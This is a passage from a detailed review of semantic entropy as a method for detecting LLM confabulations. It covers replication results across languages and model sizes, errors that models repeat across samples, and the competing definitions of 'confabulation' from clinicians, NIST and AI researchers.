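| Naive entropy, with or without length correction | 0% | 13% to 19% |

Under neutral grading, semantic entropy as the Nature paper defines it reached the top three more often than any other measure, including the team's own. This is good evidence for semantic entropy, because the researchers had an interest in their own measure doing better. G-NLL came out narrowly ahead only when each measure was graded in the way that favored it most.

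The evidence has limits. All the neutral figures are multiples of one sixteenth, which implies that there were only 16 combinations, so the gap between 56% and 38% would be three of them. A top-three ranking also doesn't measure the size of a lead. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that when a single judge model does the grading, the standard deviation of a method's measured score can reach 0.04. Using four different judges roughly halved this. Many leads in this field are no larger than 0.04.

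The table shows most clearly that naive entropy never reached the top three under neutral grading. This supports the Nature paper's central idea that a detector should count meanings instead of wordings.

### Other languages

The Nature experiments were in English. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu on four models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.3 70B. They had GPT-4o-mini translate roughly 7,400 English questions about capitals, countries and official languages. They also took about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from an existing multilingual collection, which does not cover Urdu.

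A model can answer a question correctly in one language but guess in another. One of the questions was about the capital of Irion County, Texas. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

The study applied the method to new settings rather than repeating the original procedure. The researchers drew 20 answers per question and grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of their content, instead of testing whether the answers imply each other. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. Each cell below gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over the four models, followed by the share of questions the models answered correctly.

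| Questions | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.71 / 77% | 0.64 / 64% | 0.59 / 32% | 0.61 / 28% | 0.59 / 26% |
| Countries | 0.77 / 78% | 0.68 / 51% | 0.70 / 34% | 0.70 / 28% | 0.70 / 27% |
| Official languages | 0.68 / 81% | 0.66 / 74% | 0.69 / 41% | 0.66 / 31% | 0.69 / 38% |
| Science, multiple choice | 0.62 / 61% | 0.63 / 54% | 0.57 / 42% | 0.56 / 42% | – |
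| Humanities, multiple choice | 0.61 / 66% | 0.62 / 56% | 0.57 / 46% | 0.56 / 42% | – |

Semantic entropy did as well on official languages in Hindi and Urdu as in English, which supports Datta and colleagues' conclusion that detectors suffer much less than the models do when the language has little training text. That conclusion is too generous for capitals, where semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.71 in English to 0.59 in Urdu. Because an AUROC of 0.5 is already chance, while accuracy can fall to zero, this drop is larger than it looks. Semantic entropy lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

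Even the English scores are mostly lower than those in the Nature paper. The grouping step may be one reason. Embeddings capture how similar two texts are, so the names of two different towns may end up in the same cluster. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to give a letter and then a short explanation, so differences between explanations could outweigh a difference between letters.

A trained detector, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations at the first word of the answer, did much better. Its averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.90, against 0.56 to 0.77 for semantic entropy. One of the researchers, Muhammad Bilal Zafar, had co-written the earlier paper that the detector builds on. The detector also had a large advantage, because the researchers trained it on 80% of the questions in each collection and language and tested it on the rest.

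When they trained a version of it only on English and tested it on the other languages, it lost that advantage. On capitals, its average fell to between 0.52 and 0.62. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, then had the higher average in 11 of the 12 combinations of factual question set and foreign language, but it still did worse on every multiple-choice set. Farquhar and colleagues found much the same when they tested their trained classifier on a collection it had not seen.

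### Very small models

The worst result for semantic entropy comes from *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which compared six detectors on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using five samples per question. Semantic entropy's AUROC was below 0.5, meaning it tended to give correct answers higher error scores than wrong ones. Two other detectors also scored below 0.5. Self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, at 0.688.

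Cherif was building a benchmark and a system for choosing among detectors, so had no obvious reason to favor one over another. The test is small, however, with 200 answers in each of three subject areas. The share of wrong answers was 37 times higher in one area than in another, so the area with the fewest errors had at most five. If Cherif pooled the three areas to compute the scores, the reversal could come from differences between subjects rather than from a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones within a subject. A model of this size may also be so uncertain on every question that its correct answers vary as much as its mistakes.

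Cherif also reports that semantic entropy gave the best-calibrated scores of the six once its direction was reversed. To rely on that fix, a user would first have to grade a set of answers to learn which direction was right.

### Medicine and recent models

Medicine is one of the uses Farquhar and colleagues had in mind, but the Spotify team skipped the biomedical collection. Nikitin and colleagues did test it, and P(True) outperformed semantic entropy with the two largest models. The questions in that collection test biomedical knowledge rather than patient care. The study of British obstetrics and gynaecology questions is closer to medical practice, but it covers only one model and one specialty.

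The newest model in the short-answer tests above is Mistral Small, which newer models have long since surpassed. Most evidence on later models comes from the long-text studies discussed earlier, in which Zhao and colleagues got good scores and Bouchard and colleagues got poor ones. Neither team repeated the Nature experiment on short questions, so their results don't show whether an AUROC near 0.79 would hold for a leading 2026 model.

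### Which parts replicate?

The original scores have been reproduced only under narrow conditions. With the original code, an original model and eight samples, the Spotify team got an average of 0.79. When Datta and colleagues changed the clustering method, the questions and the models, their scores in English ranged from 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B on countries to 0.55 for Llama 3.3 70B on humanities questions. In Cherif's test of very small models, the score was below 0.5. A company that wants to use the method cannot assume it will score 0.79, and would have to grade a sample of its own model's answers to find out how well it works.

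The ranking of methods replicates in part. Semantic entropy still beats naive entropy when researchers change the model, clustering method or grader, including in papers by rivals. Its advantage over P(True) is large for some older models, small for Mistral Small, and absent in over half of Nikitin and colleagues' comparisons. Semantic entropy also beats G-NLL in the available comparisons if the user can generate about five samples, but those comparisons do not include long answers or the strongest models. Trained detectors beat semantic entropy when researchers train them on questions like those in the test, but they often lose to it when the language or subject changes.

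## Which errors does semantic entropy miss?

In the University of Oxford's announcement, Farquhar described the method's main gap: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Consistent mistakes include the kinds of error that Farquhar and colleagues distinguish from confabulation, such as misconceptions learned from the training text. Their entropy can be zero, as it was for the ten answers of "Titan" in the earlier example.

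The Nature paper's scores combine repeated errors with confabulations, so they can't show how much repeated errors reduce the method's performance. A 2025 study separated the two kinds of error.

### Errors that a model repeats in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these mistakes self-consistent errors. They start with the model's greedy answer and, if it is wrong, sample 15 more at temperature 0.5, without top-p or top-k limits. An entailment model then compares the 16 answers in pairs, using Kuhn and colleagues' test of bidirectional entailment. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers have the same meaning, and inconsistent if any of them differs.

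The researchers tested detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, and Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, using questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers against the reference answers, and the researchers left out refusals. When they checked 300 of the grades by hand, they disagreed with one.

For each model and collection, they built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The wrong answers are all self-consistent errors in one set and all inconsistent errors in the other. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the eight combinations of model and collection, with the range in parentheses.

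| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 (0.36 to 0.54) | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.92) |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.63) | 0.75 (0.65 to 0.86) |
| P(True) | 0.66 (0.53 to 0.75) | 0.79 (0.67 to 0.85) |
| Probe, with training on the other collection | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.79) | 0.89 (0.86 to 0.92) |
| Probe, with training on the same collection | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.86) | 0.91 (0.86 to 0.96) |
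| Same-collection probe plus a second model | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.93) | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.98) |

Among the three detectors that need no training, semantic entropy was the best on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones. P(True) did better on self-consistent errors, perhaps partly because Tan and colleagues showed the model only the question and one answer. In the Nature tests, the P(True) prompt also listed ten sampled answers, so ten identical wrong answers could mislead the model.

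The probes also did worse on self-consistent errors, by 0.10 to 0.14 on average. The researchers conclude that such errors are harder to distinguish from correct answers even using the model's internal states.

### Why the score falls below chance

A score of 0.46 looks worse than guessing, but it follows almost directly from the definition. AUROC counts a tie as half. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of exactly zero, it can't score higher than any right answer. It ties with the right answers whose entropy is also zero and loses to all the others. If s is the share of right answers with zero entropy, then

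AUROC = s / 2

If every self-consistent error has zero semantic entropy, the AUROC for separating these errors from correct answers cannot exceed 0.5. It would be 0.45 if the samples agreed on 90% of the questions the model gets right. Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, so a few self-consistent errors must have had some entropy. Tan and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten samples, and if they drew these separately from the 15 used to identify self-consistent errors, a different answer could have appeared by chance.

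Much of the failure therefore follows from how the researchers chose the test set. They picked errors on which the samples agree, then tested a detector that looks for disagreement. The same procedure raises semantic entropy's score on the inconsistent errors, since each has at least one differing answer among the 16 samples. An ordinary test contains both kinds of error and gives a score in between, which depends on how common each kind is. The other detectors' scores are more informative because agreement among samples does not determine them.

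Whether an error counts as self-consistent also depends on the sampling temperature. If a model gives a wrong one-token answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2 at temperature 1, those probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. Fifteen samples will then all repeat the wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with less than 4% at temperature 1. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so some errors that Tan and colleagues count as self-consistent would probably have varied across samples in the Nature experiments.

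### Larger models and reasoning models

Tan and colleagues also counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 72B. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. This is the study's more worrying result, because it doesn't depend on how well any detector performs. As models improve, self-consistent errors, which repeated sampling does not reveal, make up a growing share of their mistakes.

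A plausible explanation is that a larger model has learned more facts and so guesses less often, while large and small models alike learn misconceptions that are common in the training text. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the data, or biases from later stages of training, as possible causes, but they did not test either.

If the pattern is general, semantic entropy's AUROC should fall as models grow, but the Nature paper found no drop between 7 and 70 billion parameters. In the Spotify rerun, the AUROC was about the same for a 24-billion-parameter model as for one with 3 billion. Both studies sampled at temperature 1, which may have kept more errors inconsistent across samples.

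Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this makes their errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with themselves by switching the reasoning on and off. Each model answered the questions in five collections eight times at temperature 0.6. For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers, picked at random, are the same:

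C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times the wrong answer a appears. If three of five wrong answers are 12 and the other two are 15, C is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4.

C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons of model and collection, and nothing else about the model changed within each comparison. On a set of 500 math problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, reducing the number of questions on which they got less than half of the samples right by a factor of 2.7. A user would see fewer errors, but the remaining ones would be harder to find by looking for disagreement among samples. Althoubi did not test semantic entropy itself.

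Agreement among samples can be misleading on difficult questions. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 answered GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice set of very hard science questions. When more than 80% of the model's samples agreed, the answer they agreed on was wrong 48% of the time. Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. The 48% is a rough figure, because Ding used runs by students who did not record the exact version of the model.

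*Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes a rival to semantic entropy, reports that in some question sets nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong. Unanimous answers have an entropy of zero, so on those sets zero entropy would be weak evidence that an answer is right. The share of wrong answers depends on how hard the questions are and should be much lower where the model rarely errs.

### Can a second model find them?

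Drawing more samples from the same model is unlikely to help much. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, simulated GPT-4.1's answers as independent draws from a fixed set of preferences for each question. On GPQA-Diamond, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement seen when the majority answer was wrong. If the model favors a wrong answer, further samples mostly show the same preference.

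A different model may have other favorites. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. They therefore added a second model to their probe. It reads the question and the first model's answer without writing anything, and a second probe classifies its hidden states. The final score is

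(1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the second model)

where the researchers choose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that works best on a separate set of questions. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. When the probes learned from one collection and faced the other, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Earlier methods that compare the sampled answers of two models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question, while this one needs a single pass through the second model.

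The gain from adding a second model depends on which model is added. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ, the probe alone scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model raised this to 0.836, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the combined score did not use the 7B model's hidden states. Much of the benefit may come from the larger model answering more of the questions correctly. Someone with access to a larger model could ask it the question directly.

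Different models also share mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent. The 60% is compatible with the 9.6% because the 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which the first model consistently erred, including those that the second model got right.

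### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, so it should be a hard test for semantic entropy. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *The Confidence Manifold*, drawing five samples per question at temperature 0.7 and grouping them with a version of DeBERTa.

As expected, average entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58, and it ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across the four models reported. If each sample counts equally, one differing answer out of five gives an entropy of 0.50, so averages this low suggest that the five answers usually agreed, whether they were right or wrong.

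Probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 on the same four models, but the comparison favors them. The researchers trained the probes on labeled TruthfulQA answers and applied them to answers from that dataset instead of answers the model wrote. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged just 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, although training on several sets together improved this considerably. Two of the four models are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, so their results are weak evidence about current systems.

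P(True) also failed on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.48 with Qwen2 7B. With the same prompt, it scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, which suggests that the TruthfulQA questions caused the failure rather than a faulty setup. This check did not cover semantic entropy.

Cho and colleagues also trained probes to predict semantic entropy, much as Kossen and colleagues had done. These probes also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

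### False claims that follow other false claims

A model can also become consistent partway through a text, because everything it writes after a false claim has to continue from that claim. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested whether semantic entropy is lower for the false claims that follow.

Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, generated 25 versions of each answer on a wide range of topics. Anthropic's Claude, with access to web search, split the answers into claims and checked them. For each false claim, DeBERTa classified each of the other versions as supporting it, contradicting it or doing neither, and Chakrabarti computed the entropy over those three groups. The table gives the average entropy.

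| Model | First false claim in an answer | False claims directly after another false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

The entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the follow-on claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them (10,900 against 2,858). According to Chakrabarti, the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps when it starts to invent something, then falls at least halfway back within a single token, because fluent text is easy to continue even when it is false.

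These results are weaker evidence against semantic entropy than they appear. Chakrabarti compared false claims with other false claims and did not report how well the score separates false claims from true ones. Chakrabarti also states that the paper is not a comparison of detectors, and leaves a human check of Claude's labels to future work.

The scoring rule may explain part of the gap. If none of the other versions mentions a claim, DeBERTa should put all of those versions in the "neither" group, and the entropy will be zero. An invented detail that appears in only one version would then look certain. If follow-on claims are more likely to be such details, their entropy will be lower even when the model is guessing. The Nature procedure for biographies should avoid this problem, because the model answers a direct question about each claim. An early mistake can still affect the later answers,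 though.

### Right answers that vary

Semantic entropy also makes the opposite mistake of flagging correct answers that vary harmlessly. Sometimes the clustering causes this, as when it separated a year from a full date in the BSkyB example. In other cases the answers differ in meaning but are all correct, as with the question about Katherine Ryan's profession.

Uncertainty can be aleatoric, which here would come from a question that allows several answers, or epistemic, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two, and they write that better ways of doing so would allow their approach to go beyond entropy. Until then, the method works best on questions with a single right answer, and most of the datasets used to test it consist of such questions.

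Tan and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often right answers vary. By the formula above, the share of right answers with an entropy above zero was at least 1 − 2 × AUROC. That minimum is 27% for Mistral on SciQ, where the AUROC was 0.36, and between 4% and 11% for the five other combinations with an AUROC below 0.5. A user who treated any disagreement as a warning would have wrongly flagged at least these shares of right answers, even at the low temperature of 0.5.

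Raising the temperature exposes more errors but also causes more false alarms. In the earlier example, where the model prefers a wrong answer with probability 0.8, ten samples include at least one different answer 89% of the time at temperature 1 and 45% of the time at 0.5. If the model instead prefers a right answer with probability 0.9, the figures are 65% and 12%. A higher cutoff would remove many false alarms but would also miss the wrong answers on which only one sample differs.

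## Do researchers agree on what "confabulation" means?

They do not. Farquhar and colleagues describe confabulation in two ways that can conflict. Neurologists and a US government agency each use the word in yet another way. A 2026 paper co-written by Yarin Gal, the senior author of the Nature paper, gives it a meaning that is in some cases the opposite of the 2024 one. Semantic entropy therefore detects confabulations under some of these definitions but not under others.

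### A behavior and a cause

The Nature paper defines a confabulation by its behavior, as a wrong answer that changes with the random seed. Anyone can check for this by asking the question again, which Farquhar and colleagues call "a key test" in their blog post. But in the paper's discussion, they write that the method detects hallucinations "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge", a claim about cause that sampling alone cannot confirm.

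Missing knowledge and inconsistent answers often occur together, as when a model that has never seen a person's birthday gives a different date each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines confabulation as arbitrary or inconsistent answers caused by missing knowledge.

Either can also occur alone. In the sotorasib example, a model that sometimes answers with the right mutation, G12C, and sometimes with the wrong one, G12D, may have learned the fact but occasionally sample the wrong final letter. Or it may have learned only that the drug acts on a KRAS mutation and be guessing the letter, in which case its samples would look the same.

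Conversely, a model with no information can repeat one guess. Suppose a model has never seen the name of a county's capital and answers with the county's best-known town 97% of the time. Ten samples will then all agree in about 74% of cases, giving an entropy of zero. This is a confabulation by the causal description, but usually not by the behavioral one.

Farquhar and colleagues connect the two with the principle that a model will be uncertain where its output is going to be arbitrary. They take the method's success as a sign that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had argued. But their experiments did not examine what the models had learned, so they did not test the causal description.

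### What the word means in the clinic

Farquhar and colleagues cite a history by the psychiatrist German Berrios as a source for the term. *Confabulations (I)*, a later review by Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues (2011), traces the idea to Korsakoff, who described patients who made false statements they believed were correct. The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch called such a statement an "honest lie".

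Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, gives the example of Henry, whose memory is impaired after damage to the front of his brain. He correctly says that he is married with four children, but he says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he says that he adopted them, which is also false.

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man, C, who entered a London hospital in the early 2000s. C had Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine, in his case after heavy drinking. He gave the year as 1976 and said he had worked the year before as an aircraft technician, a job he had actually held 30 years earlier. On admission he named Richard Nixon as the US president, and some ten weeks later he named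 Carter, who was also president in the 1970s.

Clinicians can call a patient's answer a confabulation even if it stays the same from one occasion to the next. One definition in the review, Talland's, excludes "random guesses", which are close to what the Nature paper means by arbitrary answers. The 2017 clinical trial report *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* instead emphasizes persistence, saying that patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction.

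Clinicians also disagree on the cause. An old theory is that patients confabulate to fill the gaps left by amnesia, but Lorente-Rovira and colleagues list evidence that this is not a full explanation. Patients with Korsakoff syndrome tend to stop confabulating even while their severe amnesia persists, and healthy people do not usually confabulate when their memory fails. The review's working definition instead attributes confabulation to a problem in retrieving memories. That fits C, many of whose false statements were real memories placed in the wrong decade.

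Researchers even disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. Bortolotti prefers definitions that require only a lack of supporting evidence, because a person without access to the evidence can still be right by accident. Similarly, the psychologists Coltheart and Turner say a person confabulates when they do not have the answer to a question, give one anyway instead of saying "I don't know", and do not intend to deceive. By that definition, if a model is guessing between the mutations "G12C" and "G12D", either answer would be a confabulation, even though "G12C" is correct. Semantic entropy fits that definition better than the Nature paper's own, because it gives the question the same score whether the guess is right or wrong.

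None of this shows that a language model confabulates in the clinical sense. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, a 2026 psychiatric comparison, finds that models resemble confabulating patients in observable behavior, such as gap-filling, but not in mechanism. Models have no memories of personal experiences that they could misplace.

### A name for every confident falsehood

Other writers want "confabulation" to replace "hallucination" altogether. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model does not perceive anything. They consider its making things up closer to confabulation.

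The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a similarly broad sense in July 2024, a month after the Nature paper appeared. Its Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide for organizations and part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists confabulation among twelve risks. NIST defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, and gives "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names. NIST also applies the term to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements in the same context, and to invented citations and false chains of reasoning.

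NIST's definition does not require a confabulation to be arbitrary. If a model has learned a misconception from its training text and repeats it in every sample, NIST would call the answer a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues would not. A company that follows NIST's guide and uses semantic entropy to control "confabulation" would therefore cover only part of the risk that the guide describes.

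According to a footnote in the profile, commenters objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. "Confabulation" is open to the same objection because it names a symptom in human patients. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that risk in their proposal.

### An error that no rephrasing corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) redefined "confabulation" while trying to settle the meaning of "hallucination" in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They first audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as a departure from a source document, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Another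 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge to correct its errors, but most of those (11% of all the papers) had not checked whether rewording the question would be enough.

They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. When asked which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations, 19 selected whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it. The respondents answered before they saw the new definitions, so this is fair evidence that researchers want some such distinction. The survey gives weaker support for the test Kim and colleagues chose, which measures sensitivity to the prompt, because at most half of the respondents selected that dimension.

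The test works on questions with known answers. The researchers put a question to a model and, if the answer is wrong, try again with reworded questions, different instructions and different sampling settings, none of which adds information. The question then gets one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one of the variants produces the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variant produces the right answer, and in at least one the model admits that it is unsure.
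- **Confabulation:** the model answers wrongly, without expressing any doubt, under every variant.

Kim and colleagues count only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a psychology experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer two, although they know Noah built it. The researchers chose "confabulation" because they take the clinical term to mean errors caused by missing or inaccessible knowledge. The clinical dispute over gap-filling makes that reading less secure than they suggest. Kim and colleagues do not cite the Nature paper, although Gal co-wrote both papers.

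### The same errors under each definition

The table applies the definitions to five patterns of error. It assumes that the model's first answer is wrong and confidently stated.

| What the model does | Nature paper | Kim and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in some samples and wrong in others (Sotorasib) | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Confabulation |
| Wrong in a different way each time, and never right (STARD10, if no variant gives its real function) | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
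| The same wrong answer under every seed and wording (Titan as the largest moon) | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer under every seed, but right after a rewording | Unclear | Semantic illusion | Confabulation |
| Wrong in some samples, "I don't know" in others, and never right | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation |

The 2024 Nature paper and Kim and colleagues' 2026 paper classify the Sotorasib and Titan patterns in opposite ways. Sotorasib, the Nature paper's leading example of a confabulation, is not one by the 2026 definition, while Titan, a misconception that the Nature paper excludes, is a typical case. Both definitions cover the STARD10 pattern, in which the answers vary but are never right. Kim and colleagues obscure this overlap when they write that inconsistency across samples "is exactly what defines" a semantic illusion,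 because their formal definition also requires one of the variants to be right.

It is unclear whether a wrong answer that changes only when the question is reworded counts as a confabulation, because wording is arguably an irrelevant detail, like the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues vary only the seed, so their method would miss such an error. They mention rephrasing the question as a possible extension.

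Kim and colleagues interpret a semantic illusion as knowledge that the model has but applies inconsistently, but a lucky guess can get the same label. Their 30 rewordings, three instructions and five sampling settings make 450 combinations. If a model that knew nothing about a birthday picked a random date each time, it would have a 71% chance of being right at least once in 450 tries. A real model would repeat its answers far more often, particularly at low temperatures, but the problem grows with more variants and fewer plausible answers.

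In the paper's checks, the rewordings left the probability of the right answer almost unchanged on average, which rules out hints in the rewordings but not luck. For a typical semantic illusion, 13% of the rewordings produced the right answer with one model and 17% with the other, or four to five out of 30. That is more than a single fluke, but a model guessing between two similar mutations would be right at least as often.

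Conversely, an item classed as a confabulation may be a fact the model could produce under some wording nobody tried. Adding wording variants can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the other way round, so Kim and colleagues describe the share of confabulations as an upper bound on the knowledge a model cannot reach.

The two tests also need different information. A tester can check whether a model's answers vary without knowing the right answer, but must know it in advance to separate a semantic illusion from a confabulation. Researchers can therefore use Kim and colleagues' labels to diagnose a model on a benchmark, but not to warn users about new questions.

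### How the labels change the results

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without any reference documents. They used greedy decoding and four sampling settings, which combined a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 with a top-p of 0.80 or 0.95. Three instructions asked for only a short answer. In a second version of the labeling, they also told the models to reply "I don't know" if uncertain.

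Labels based on about ten rewordings agreed well with those based on all 30 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8). Across the sampling settings, Llama gave exactly the same text only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the original questions only. The table shows the label shares with ten rewordings, then the average results of the seven uncertainty-based detectors. The first figure in each cell is for the labels without the "I don't know" instruction, and the second is for the labels with it.

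| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 36% / 4% | 62% / 64% | 2% / 32% |
| Average hallucination score | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| Errors that the detectors missed | 34% / 50% | 36% / 36% | 23% / 31% |
| Flagged errors that the methods corrected | 3.9% / 2.2% | 29.5% / 30.4% | 0% / 0.4% |

One added instruction reduced the share of confabulations from 36% to 4%. Most of them became expressed uncertainty, a category that requires only one admission of doubt among all the variants of a question. A model can therefore confidently state a falsehood in reply to the original question, and Kim and colleagues will not count it as a hallucination if the model wrote "I don't know" in reply to another version. This seems inconsistent with their concern that a confident error gives the reader no reason to check it.

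The same rule affects how to read the detector scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-based detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty, which received the highest scores both times. They treat this as a failure, but a warning would still be useful to a user who got a confident wrong answer to the original question, however the model would have answered another version of it.

The seven detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained after the model was invited to admit ignorance. These are plausibly the hardest errors to detect, because the model asserted them under every wording even when it was allowed to decline. The figure is rough, however, because it covers only 4% of the errors and the standard deviation across the detectors was 33.5 percentage points. Without the invitation, the seven detectors missed confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions.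 Kim and colleagues found that confabulations were harder to detect in that setting, by 6%, only across all the methods.

The difference in correction is much larger. About 30% of flagged semantic illusions were corrected, compared with 2% to 4% of confabulations. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a model that sometimes produces the right answer is easier to correct than one that never does. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were never given the variants, and that the gap also appears for methods that do not use rewording. This shows that the labels predict something about new attempts, but semantic illusions still have an advantage by definition. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, far more than other methods, but they also did better on semantic illusions.

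Semantic entropy is not among the 14 methods. The closest is SelfCheckGPT, which also compares repeated samples. Kim and colleagues group it with one other method that takes account of how answers vary. Without the "I don't know" instruction, this group detected confabulations almost as often as semantic illusions, possibly because many confabulations in the 2026 sense are wrong in a different way each time, as with STARD10. Semantic entropy should detect those but miss the ones that the model repeats. It should detect semantic illusions only if the answer changes with the seed and not just with the wording.

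## How much of hallucination is confabulation?

The answer depends on how confabulation is defined. NIST applies the word to every confident falsehood, which makes nearly all hallucination confabulation. The Nature paper applies it only to wrong answers that change with the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues did not measure what share of hallucinations these make up, but inferred from their detectors' scores that there must be many.

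The 2024 Nature paper's claim that confabulations are a substantial portion of model failures is probably right for the models it tested, although the inference is weak. The paper's detection scores imply that a model's sampled answers disagreed with each other on more than half of the questions it got wrong. The evidence on newer models is mixed, and in one 2026 study the share ranged from 1% to 61% depending on the questions.

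### The inference and its weak points

Semantic entropy detects only errors that vary between samples. Embedding regression, a trained classifier used in the same tests, can in principle learn to recognize errors of any kind. Yet semantic entropy had the higher average AUROC, 0.790 against 0.687. Farquhar and colleagues take this to suggest that confabulations are "a principal category of errors for actual generations". Farquhar told TIME that the percentage of confabulations was difficult to quantify but likely large, because a method that detects only confabulations "makes a big dent on overall correctness".

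Semantic entropy's win over the classifier shows that most errors vary only if the classifier was good at finding the errors it could in principle find. It had only 400 graded questions per collection to learn from. The probe that Tan and colleagues trained did better than semantic entropy even on errors that vary, with an average AUROC of 0.91 against 0.88. By the same argument, a win for the probe would show that most errors do not vary. A simpler explanation is that the ranking depends on how well the researchers trained the classifier, which makes it weak evidence about the mix of errors.

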